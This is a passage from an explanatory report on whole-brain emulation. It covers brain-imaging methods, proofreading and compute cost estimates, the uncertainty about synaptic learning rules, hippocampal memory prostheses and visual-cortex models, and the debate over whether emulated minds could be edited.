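To measure synapses, researchers need very sharp images. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, but an ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes can show these details because electrons have much shorter wavelengths than visible light. Some laboratories slice the tissue first and then image each slice. Others image the top of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the newly exposed surface. The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once. They capture up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but average between 100 and 200 million over the long run because of downtime and sample changes.

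Electron microscopes produce grey images that show shapes well but molecules badly, and light microscopes can't normally resolve the smallest details. Expansion microscopy avoids both problems by enlarging the tissue. A technician soaks the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies and adds water, which makes the gel swell evenly and expand the tissue with it. After a sixteen-fold expansion, a detail 20 nanometres wide measures 320 nanometres, and a light microscope can see it. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse. Using a 2025 method called LICONN, researchers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. They could trace the neurons about as accurately as with electron images.

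X-rays are another option because they pass through thick tissue, which avoids much of the slicing. The SYNAPSE consortium, which coordinates about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), plans to image an entire human brain with 300-nanometre voxels. At that resolution the images will show cells and long-range fibres, but showing single synapses would require expanding the tissue first.

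### Proofreading and what AI has changed

The next step is to trace each neuron through the images. An axon one millimetre long spans 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If software lost track of an axon once in every 100,000 images, it would fail on about 40% of axons this long, and many axons are far longer. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the tracing of a fly neuron, but around 40 hours for the local axon of a large neuron in the mouse cortex.

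For years, proofreading was the largest cost in every budget. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining the neuron fragments left by tracing software. A second network, which processes a larger area, then judges whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Its developers reported that proofreaders could get through 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall to between $83 million and $250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Zanichelli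 and colleagues point out that the gain was achieved with high-quality images and had yet to be demonstrated on other data.

An 84-fold gain is not enough to make proofreading a human brain affordable. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so proofreading it would take about 18 billion hours. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, it would cost about $180 billion. Software would have to improve roughly another hundredfold to reduce the cost to under $2 billion. This may well happen, since every correction a person makes is also training data for the next version.

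The nonprofit E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to give each cell genes for a random combination of up to 18 marker proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if a stretch between them is missing. In mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling with a single colour. But the neurons have to make the proteins before they die, so a person who wanted to be copied this way would need to have the genes delivered throughout the brain while still alive. One of the better viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

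### What a human scan would take

At 10 nanometres per voxel, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes each, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 trillion gigabytes. One estimate put the world's storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. But one compression method has shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without harming later tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (19 billion gigabytes). A large data centre can hold several exabytes, so storage would be expensive but possible.

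Machine time is harder to obtain. A microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second images 6.3 × 10¹⁵ in a year, so it would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain. The table shows the same calculation for other methods, assuming that the scan must finish in ten years. The last two columns cover only the machines, not staff, buildings, chemicals or repairs.

| Method | Speed assumed | Machine-years | Machines for ten years | Price of machines |
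|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes with 91 beams | 200 million voxels a second | 190,000 | 19,000 | $10–190 billion |
| Expansion, light-sheet microscopes (davidad, 2023) | 10,000 cubic micrometres of swollen tissue a second | 6 million | 600,000 | $120 billion |
| Expansion, LICONN on a standard microscope | 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours | 890,000 | 89,000 | $18–45 billion |
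| Expansion, LICONN with much faster optics | 56 times the row above | 16,000 | 1,600 | $0.3–0.4 billion |
| Expansion, synchrotron X-rays (davidad, 2023) | About one cubic millimetre of swollen tissue a minute | 3,000 | 300 beamlines | $3 billion |

Two rows come from *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a plan by the researcher known as davidad. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also took part. The price of 600,000 microscopes is davidad's estimate. The group worked out that the microscopes would fill a floor about the size of Tesla's Nevada factory.

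Running costs could easily exceed these prices. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging budget for the mouse by the 2,400-fold difference in brain volume gives $480 billion to $720 billion for a human. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones, starting from a mouse map that costs a few hundred million dollars and assuming that proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic. The summary sheet by Zanichelli and colleagues also uses $100 billion as its threshold for a human map. That is a little over $1 per neuron, roughly the reconstruction cost on their trend line for 2030. But reconstruction currently costs about $100 per neuron in small animals, and more for the large, branching neurons of mammals.

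The cheap rows of the table depend on equipment that nobody has yet shown to work for this purpose. An existing optical system images a whole expanded mouse brain in a day, but its resolution is far too low to trace every neuron, so engineers would have to sharpen the image without losing speed. The X-ray row assumes a tenfold gain over the speed davidad started from. SYNAPSE has reported about that speed on unexpanded tissue, so this part looks realistic.

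X-rays reveal little about molecules. In the discussion, davidad thought it about 70% likely that measuring the proteins in neurons' membranes would hold up the project, because these proteins determine how a cell responds to a signal. If the size of a synapse and the shape of its cell predicted which proteins the membrane contains, cheap X-ray scans would be enough. To find out, davidad would use expansion microscopy on samples from every brain area and look for a reliable relationship between shape and protein.

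### Chips and memory

Running the finished model takes less equipment than making the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million arithmetic operations a second for a simple point neuron and 4 million for one with five compartments. The table applies the same figures to 86 billion human neurons. Its calculation for synapses assumes 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 time steps a second.

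| Part of the model | Calculation | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 86 billion × 0.3 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five-compartment neurons | 86 billion × 4 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses, updated at every step | 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 steps | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 170 trillion × 100 operations × 1 spike | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Schons's total for a human brain, about 10¹⁹, is close to the third row. Most of that computation is unnecessary, because human cortical neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in nearly every time step. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating at once how much its state has decayed since the last spike. Each update takes more operations, but the program needs thousands of times fewer updates.

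With that shortcut, simulating a human brain with five-compartment neurons takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ a second on ordinary arithmetic. Its much higher advertised speeds apply to the dense matrix calculations used in AI, which brain models mostly do not use. About 5,000 of these chips could therefore do the arithmetic.

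They could not hold the brain in memory, however. At up to 30 kilobytes per neuron, most of it presumably for synapses, the model fills about 2.6 petabytes. That would take more than 32,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 9,000 Blackwell Ultras, which have 288. Schons estimates that an emulation with the simplest neurons would need 20,000 GPUs for a human brain and 20 for a mouse brain. An emulation that learns would need even more memory, because it has to record each synapse's recent activity.

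Moving the data is a separate problem. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse at every step, it must move 27 exabytes a second, which would take the memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s. Reading synapses only when a spike reaches them avoids most of this traffic too, but the spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, which chips read slowly. Many spikes also have to travel between chips. In the Fudan simulation, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

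### How fast an emulation could think

If 20,000 H100s share the emulation of a brain of five-compartment neurons, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and does about 400 operations per neuron per step. Those 1.7 billion operations take 26 microseconds, and each step represents 100 microseconds of brain time. The emulation could therefore run at most about four times faster than a person, before allowing for synapses or messages. Less precise arithmetic might double that speed.

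In Hanson's economy of emulated workers, a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. He assumes that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. This is reasonable because neurons work in parallel, so an operator can speed up an em by spreading its neurons across more chips, giving each chip less to do. By the arithmetic above, an em a thousand times faster than a person would need about five million H100s, each holding some 17,000 neurons.

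At that speed, communication between chips becomes the limit. A message between chips in different parts of a data centre takes about a microsecond, but a thousandfold emulation has to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond. Because a spike in the brain usually takes a millisecond or so to affect a distant neuron, the chips can collect their spikes and exchange them every ten steps. That allows one microsecond per exchange, which is only just feasible. It would be much easier on a compact, purpose-built machine with short connections and memory beside the processors.

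The two estimates differ mainly in the hardware they assume. Today's GPUs could run an emulation at a few times human speed, while Hanson assumes cheaper, specialised machines that people would have had decades and strong commercial reasons to develop. The arithmetic doesn't rule out such machines, but the first emulations will probably run on hardware closer to today's GPUs and could be slower than the people they emulate.

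### The rules of learning

A destructive scan captures one instant. At best it reveals how strong each synapse was when the brain died, and an emulation also has to know how that strength would have changed. If w is the strength of a synapse, the model needs a rule F:

dw/dt = F(w, activity of both neurons, surrounding chemistry)

The scan supplies w but not F. In one well-known kind of rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one:

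Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, τ sets how close together they must be, and A is the largest possible change. Take A = 0.01, τ = 20 milliseconds and spikes 10 milliseconds apart. Each pairing then adds 0.006, and a hundred pairings raise a synapse from 1 to about 1.6. If A is really 0.005, the synapse reaches only about 1.3, but the scan would have looked the same in both cases.

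*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* compares a copy without such rules to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. The discussion includes an argument that such a copy could still think. People react within fractions of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much farther. The rest of the processing must therefore be electrical and take place across cell membranes. A scan of synapses and membranes, including their proteins, would therefore capture everything involved in quick thought.

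A commenter replied that most of what we care about takes longer than five minutes and may depend on synapses changing during that time. The frozen copy might then be able to do only what the person already did by habit. Nobody knows exactly which abilities it would keep. A model with slightly wrong rules for changing synapses could be even harder to detect than a frozen one. People who take benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, can hold a conversation and fail to remember it the next day, so a short interview with an emulation would reveal little about how well it learns.

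The most direct way to find the rules would be to watch synapses change in a living brain. Microscopes can follow cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, because tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track reliably how connections change. Brain scanners reach deeper but average over huge numbers of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

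Neurons in a dish are easier to reach. A laboratory could grow them, stimulate them in a controlled way, kill them after a minute or a day and examine their molecules. Each dish gives only one end point, so the work needs many dishes. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what the work requires. The neurons also need months to mature, and they may follow different rules in a dish than in a brain.

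Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule requires no lab dishes and records every moment. But simulating a few seconds of one chemical pathway in one synapse can take thousands of processor-hours, and memories form over hours and days. The method also depends on accurate measurements of how fast the molecules react.

To test the whole pipeline, davidad favours organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in the laboratory. A team could record a living organoid's activity, then scan the organoid and check whether a model built from the scan predicts the recording. This would be an excellent test of everything that happens within seconds. It would be a weaker test of learning, because an organoid has no learned behaviour for the model to reproduce.

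Zanichelli and colleagues prefer small animals. Researchers have already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish, and are mapping the same fish's wiring. With both recordings and wiring maps from enough animals, they hope to learn how structure and molecules determine function, and then to apply the result to mammals, whose brains are too large to record completely. Early results are mixed. An AI model trained to predict the fish's activity got no better when its developers added training data from two other fish. To study learning, a laboratory would have to compare many animals scanned at different stages of training, and their wiring would differ slightly even before training.

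A team that knew enough to copy each chemical signal's effect on a synapse would also know a good deal about how to make an emulation learn faster or forget.

### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects a good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years of early 2026, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and an emulation of a generic human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, and that the costs could easily be ten times higher.

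In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and said that a human emulation was likely "a few decades away". This forecast isn't independent of the 2025 report, because the article describes that report and one of the report's authors works at the institute.

The earliest date comes from davidad, who thought in 2023 that human uploads before 2040 might be possible with unlimited funding. The funding assumption is the weak point of this forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world has spent roughly $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, and say that everyone working specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room.

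AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and even since Schons wrote, but it helps some steps much more than others. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad ranked the steps by how soon AI could speed them up. Image analysis came first and was already well under way. Next came modelling how a nervous system behaves given its wiring, then smarter control of the microscopes, then the engineering of the microscopes. Manufacturing the machines in huge numbers and keeping them running came last.

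The AI systems of late 2026 are strong at programming and mathematics, which make up most of the first two steps. The $180 billion for proofreading a human brain looks more likely to fall sharply than any other cost in these forecasts. Better AI could also speed up model fitting for the fly and the zebrafish, although Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main shortage there is experimental data. That makes the short end of the three-to-eight-year range more plausible for animals whose data already exist, but helps less with animals whose data still have to be collected.

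Schons doubts that AI will shorten the human timeline as much as people who follow AI might expect. The work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them are physical and limited by the speed of chemistry. His view is most convincing for the tissue work. He also counts skills learned over years in the laboratory as a bottleneck, but capable AI could ease this bottleneck considerably by advising a technician or controlling a robot.

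Even if AI could do all the thinking, some steps would still take time. Neurons for the learning experiments take one to three months to mature. Fixing and expanding a single section of tissue takes four or five days, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres. The team would want to copy at least one mouse first and check that the copy learns as the mouse did, because the scan destroys the brain and a missing measurement can't be recovered. The human scan would then take a year with 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist. Even if the work started today with unlimited money and no mistakes, the whole sequence seems unlikely to take less than a year or two. On ordinary budgets it will take much longer, and AI that can do most human research will very probably arrive before the first emulated person.

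## Replacing part of a brain with a fitted model: prostheses and models of visual cortex

Nobody can yet scan a whole mammalian brain in enough detail to copy it, but researchers have already bypassed small parts of mammalian brains. They recorded the signals entering and leaving a region, fitted equations that convert the incoming signals into the outgoing ones, and used the equations' output to stimulate living tissue. They didn't need a wiring diagram or the rules by which synapses change. Such a model only simulates the region, but if it can do the region's job, it could also replace that part of an emulated mind.

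### Fitting a model to the hippocampus

Signals pass through the hippocampus mainly in one direction, through areas called the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, and then on to the rest of the brain. For more than two decades, a group led by Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California and Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson at Wake Forest has been building a device to replace the link from CA3 to CA1. The device records spikes in CA3, calculates which spikes a healthy CA1 would produce in response, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern.

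Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, say that what the hippocampus does to these signals is "still largely unclear". Their multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model does not depend on knowing. It divides time into steps of 2 milliseconds and decides at each step whether each CA1 neuron fires:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t),  and the neuron fires if w(t) ≥ θ

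Here u is the effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, ε is random noise and θ is the threshold. The first term does most of the work:

u(t) = k₀ + Σ_n Σ_τ k₁(τ) x_n(t−τ) + Σ_n Σ_τ₁ Σ_τ₂ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x_n(t−τ₁) x_n(t−τ₂)

The value x_n is 1 when CA3 neuron n fires and 0 otherwise. Each CA3 neuron has its own k₁, which gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ ago, and its own k₂, which gives the extra effect of a pair of spikes. Suppose two recent spikes each add 0.4 and the threshold is 1. If the effects just added up, u would reach 0.8 and the CA1 neuron would not fire. If k₂ contributes another 0.3 because the spikes came close together, u reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires.

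The model uses activity from the previous two seconds, or 1,000 steps. Written out in full, k₁ would need 1,000 numbers for every pair of neurons and k₂ about half a million, far too many to estimate from a session of 80 to 100 trials. Song and colleagues instead build each curve from a few standard smooth shapes and fit only the amount of each shape. The fitting procedure also penalises nonzero connections, which reduces those that contribute little to zero.

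They tested the model on recordings from two rats. Each rat pressed a lever, waited, and then had to press the other lever to get a reward. The electrodes picked up 26 CA3 neurons and 19 CA1 neurons in one rat, and 43 and 17 in the other. CA1 alone contains several hundred thousand neurons. A second program then used the CA1 spikes to identify which lever the rat had pressed first. It was right 100% of the time for one rat and 91.3% for the other when given the real spikes, and 91% and 87.5% when given the spikes that the model had predicted from CA3. The model therefore preserved most of the information about the lever, although this was only one bit, left or right.

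### Rats with the device

In one experiment, Berger's team chemically disabled the link between CA3 and CA1. According to the 2019 review *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats then succeeded on more than 90% of trials with the device and on fewer than 50% without it. Guessing between the two levers would succeed about 50% of the time.

The device also helped rats with an intact hippocampus. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes eight recording sites in CA3 and eight in CA1 on each side of the brain. Stimulation began about 50 milliseconds after the equipment detected the matching activity in CA3. It improved the rats' memory if it arrived as they pressed the first lever, but the same pulses made no difference three seconds later. Stimulation patterns from a model with scrambled coefficients did not help and sometimes did harm.

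Two further results are harder to interpret. In the first, five rats received stimulation on some trials in each of 15 sessions. Their scores on the other trials also gradually rose above those of rats that had never received stimulation, apparently because the device had trained their brains. In the second, a trained rat and an inexperienced one pressed levers at the same time in separate boxes. When the model detected a strong pattern in the trained rat, the equipment sent the corresponding pulses to the other rat's CA1. The inexperienced rat then did better across delays of 8 to 16 seconds, which it had never faced. The electrodes in the two animals cannot have been touching the same neurons, so either rats share a coarse layout of activity along the hippocampus, or the pulses helped in some less specific way.

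Trained rats had to remember the lever for up to a minute, but the model uses only the previous two seconds of input. Living tissue must have held the memory during the delay, so the device replaced only one connection inside the hippocampus.

### Eight patients, and what came after

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first human test. The patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded each patient's hippocampus during a memory task, fitted a model to that patient, and later stimulated the hippocampus with the model's patterns while the patient repeated the task.

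Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports results for eight patients. In the first task, they saw a simple image, such as a coloured block, and picked it out of four or five images after a short delay. Stimulation improved their scores by 37%. In the second, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and their scores improved by 35%. These are relative gains, so a patient who went from 60% correct to 81% would count as a 35% improvement. Hampson called the device a boost to the patients' own memory, not a replacement for it. Nobody had cut the link between CA3 and CA1 in these patients, so the study could not show that the model can replace that link on its own.

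Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. Some received stimulation from the MIMO model. For the others, a second model used each patient's own recordings to extract a fixed pattern for each kind of picture, such as animals or tools, and the patient received the pattern that matched the picture on the screen. Patients received no stimulation on about a third of the trials and a control pattern on another third. The control was random pulses for the MIMO group and the pattern for a different kind of picture for the others. The table gives the share of pictures that patients later recognised correctly.

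| Stimulation and patients | None | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, impaired memory (5 patients) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| MIMO, normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| Fixed patterns, impaired memory (9) | 65.2% | 77.8% | 63.7% |
| Fixed patterns, normal memory (10) | 71.4% | 80.9% | 73.9% |

The control patterns make this much better evidence than a simple comparison with no stimulation. But Roeder and colleagues left out the pictures of buildings because they judged that category badly designed, and the fixed patterns had always made memory worse for those pictures. The number of patients given each kind of stimulation also differs between the paper's list of patients and its results. In two patients with normal memory and a history of milder head injuries, patterns for the wrong kind of picture raised scores from 81.1% to 92.2%. Roeder and colleagues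 considered whether any low-frequency stimulation might help such people.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) included pictures of buildings again in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. They tested fixed patterns in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 analysis. They compared stimulated and unstimulated trials separately for each patient and each of five kinds of picture, which gave 67 usable combinations. The matching pattern significantly improved memory in 9 combinations and worsened it in 5. The wrong pattern improved memory in 7 and worsened it in 9.

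Stimulation therefore affected memory, since chance alone would produce only three or four significant results out of 67 at the usual 5% threshold. But mismatched patterns changed memory about as often as matching ones, and the difference in how often each improved rather than worsened it is small enough to be luck. Each patient had only about seven trials with the matching pattern for each kind of picture, and Roeder and colleagues put the chance of detecting a real effect in a single combination at roughly 10%. The best results came from six patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved on at least one kind of picture. Random pulses lowered scores in all five patients who received them.

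The MIMO results are stronger, but they come from few people and short sessions. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have yet to establish whether the 2018 effect extends to larger groups and other tasks. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describes memory devices as "largely exploratory". Song, who helped to develop the MIMO device, writes in *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (2026) that current versions record and stimulate too few sites, that electrical pulses have poorly controlled effects on the surrounding tissue, and that the tasks are far simpler than everyday memory. He regards it as an open question whether writing a pattern into the hippocampus could make someone experience a memory.

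### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

Recordings from the mouse visual cortex are far larger. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched videos while a microscope measured its neurons' activity. The team then trained an artificial neural network to predict that activity from the video.

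The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to calculate what the mouse sees of the screen. Another converts its running speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert it is. Both feed a large core, which extracts visual features such as moving edges and keeps track of them over time. The last part, the readout, gives each neuron a position in the visual scene and 512 weights, one for each feature. It predicts the neuron's response by adding up the weighted features at that position.

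Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. This assumes that mice extract much the same features from a scene and differ mainly in which neurons respond to which features.

The model's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given how noisy the neurons are. With the shared core, the model reached a median score above 0.65 on new videos using under 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse. A network trained from scratch on that mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for about 42% of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses (0.65² ≈ 0.42).

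The tests on unfamiliar kinds of image are more impressive. The model was trained only on natural videos, then tested on still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. It also recovered properties that neuroscientists usually measure one neuron at a time. Many visual neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and for the 11% with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of that angle was typically 4 degrees off the measured one.

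The model received no anatomical data, but its readout weights contain information about anatomy. A simple classifier using a neuron's 512 weights identified which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. In related work, the weights helped predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for the distance between their branches.

The model lacks much of what a replacement for visual cortex would need. It covers only excitatory neurons in some visual areas, in mice that watch a screen and make no decisions. The microscope scanned each neuron six or seven times a second, so the model predicts slow changes in activity rather than single spikes. Its weights stay fixed after training, whereas a living cortex changes with experience. It also takes the mouse's eye movements and alertness from recordings, but in a working brain those would depend partly on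 the visual cortex's recent activity.

Accuracy figures for models of this kind can also exclude neurons that respond unreliably. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes another model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice but analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeats of the same image. A replacement for this area would also have to supply the signals of the other half, if the rest of the brain uses them.

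### Implants that rely on the brain to adapt

A cochlear implant is a much cruder replacement, and it works better than any memory device. It splits sound into bands of pitch and stimulates the auditory nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes, in place of the some 3,500 sensory cells in a healthy inner ear. New users often find speech robotic or hard to follow, but most understand it much better after several months. The hardware doesn't change in that time, so most of the improvement must come from the brain and from adjustments to the settings. Adults who have been deaf since birth usually gain far less, presumably because their brains never learned to interpret speech sounds.

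Movement and speech interfaces replace an output of the brain. Electrodes in the motor cortex record a small sample of neurons while a paralysed person tries to move or speak, and a program translates the activity into cursor movements or words. The user sees the result at once and can correct for a poor translation, much as people adjust to an unfamiliar computer mouse. Speech interfaces often also use a language model to choose the most plausible words. Brent Roeder, lead author on the later memory studies, says in Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most brain interfaces have relied on the brain to make sense of their signals, whereas his team tries to match what the brain already does.

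In the fly demonstrations, a trained controller for the legs made it hard to tell whether the brain model was any good. Implants raise a similar problem because the user's own brain can compensate for flaws in the model. This helps patients, but it means that an implant's success may be weak evidence that its model is good.

### Why the replacements work

A replacement can succeed because its model is right, because the brain adapts to it, or because the task demands very little. Some experiments separate these explanations better than others.

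The best evidence that the hippocampal model is partly right is that the control patterns failed. In rats, scrambled coefficients did not help. In patients, random pulses started at the same point in the trial as the model's pulses, so timing alone cannot explain the difference in their effects. This comparison matters because well-timed stimulation can help without any model of a circuit. In the experiments behind *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026), a program detected brain activity that usually precedes forgetting and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe, which improved recall of word lists.

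Adaptation explains some of the benefit in rats, whose scores rose even on trials without stimulation. It probably explains less in the patients, who had little time to adapt because the researchers mixed stimulated and unstimulated trials within sessions of about 90 minutes. Adaptation cannot explain the visual model's accuracy, because no brain receives the model's output.

The memory tasks were undemanding. A rat had to remember one bit of information, and a patient only had to recognize a picture as familiar. Either could succeed with a signal that lost nearly everything else the hippocampus normally carries. Predicting how thousands of neurons respond to unfamiliar images is a much harder test, but it tests only prediction, and nobody has used the visual model to guide a mouse's behavior.

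### What a region needs before someone can replace it

A brain region is easier to replace if an engineer can find the pathways that carry signals in and out, and if nothing important crosses its boundary by another route, such as through hormones or diffusing chemicals. Stored information makes replacement harder. A hippocampus holds traces of its owner's past, which a standard replacement fitted to other people would lack. The replacement would also need update rules to store anything new. The MIMO model has neither the traces nor the rules, because its coefficients stay fixed after fitting.

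The recordings also have to cover enough neurons in enough situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once. They also report that calcium imaging, the slower optical method that Wang and colleagues used, can record about a million in a mouse's cortex. Passive recordings alone are seldom enough to determine a model, so engineers would also have to disturb the region's inputs.

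The replacement must also stay stable when its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose it adds an error of 1% of the signal on each pass round a loop, and the rest of the brain returns 90% of any existing error. The total error settles at 10%, since 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the brain instead amplifies the existing error by 10% on each pass, the total grows to about the size of the signal after 25 passes. Tests on recorded inputs can't reveal this growth, because the model's outputs don't affect those inputs.

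*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes modelling each brain region with a neural network, training the connected networks together to reproduce whole-brain signals such as EEG, and replacing them with more realistic versions as scans improve. Nobody has tried this, and EEG is so coarse that many errors inside the regions would go undetected.

The inner ear and the retina come closest to meeting the conditions, because their signals flow almost entirely one way and they store little about a person's life. Within the brain, the link from CA3 to CA1 has the best experimental support. It has a clear direction, and a failure would mainly damage new memories. But researchers have sampled only a few dozen of its neurons at a time, and CA1's output can return to the hippocampus through neighbouring cortex.

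The cerebellum is another good candidate. The same circuit repeats throughout it, most of its output leaves through a few small clusters of cells, and people can live without it, although they move clumsily. But a replacement would have to learn, because the cerebellum continually corrects movements that go wrong. Primary visual cortex has well-understood inputs from the eyes and the best fitted models, but it exchanges signals with so many other areas that its boundary is much harder to draw. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and control their impulses, is worse in all these respects. Its connections reach most of the brain, and nobody can list the situations a recording would have to cover.

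An emulated brain would remove some of these obstacles. An engineer could record every spike crossing a region's boundary for as long as necessary, stimulate single neurons exactly, and run the original region beside its replacement to see when they diverge. But good recordings would not make a region separable from the rest of the brain, and researchers still disagree about how far the brain divides into separable parts.

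## Can an emulated mind be edited? The dispute over tweaks and modules

Hanson's comparison between the brain and old software also bears on how easily people could change an emulated mind. Programmers write source code, with readable names and comments, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the machine runs. A bank that has lost the source code of an old program can still run the program, but changing it is much harder because the object code has no labels to show what each part does.

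Hanson thinks emulated minds will arrive while scientists still understand the brain too poorly to change them much. In 1994, he wrote that people might eventually learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to change minds substantially, merge copies or split off parts of them. At that point, he wrote, "The upload era would have ended", and many of his forecasts might no longer apply. Hanson (2016) expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, and kept the restriction. Its ems can undergo only "a limited set of tweaks" and no useful reorganisation, because complex brains will still be poorly understood.

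The limit is less strict than it sounds, since Hanson assumes in his wage forecast that about 1,000 useful tweaks are available. But he doesn't expect them to transform anyone. In the later chapter *Variations*, he predicts that after a burst of early exploration, the range of feasible tweaks will grow slowly and perhaps add little value. In the book's *Introduction*, he places almost all ems near the range of human psychology. He told the journalist John Horgan that ems would also inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code", even those that no longer served a purpose (Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*).

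He could be wrong if neuroscientists understand the brain's parts sooner than he expects, or if tweaks found blindly add up to more than he expects.

### The argument on the Extropy list

In 2016 Hanson argued with Rafal Smigrodzki about the brain's parts on Extropy-Chat, an email list for people interested in radical future technology. Smigrodzki had spent several years on a failed search for genes that help wire part of the brain. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked him to imagine dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, available only as object code. Extracting one clean, general-purpose financial system from them would be very hard. Hanson thought extracting a generic mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason.

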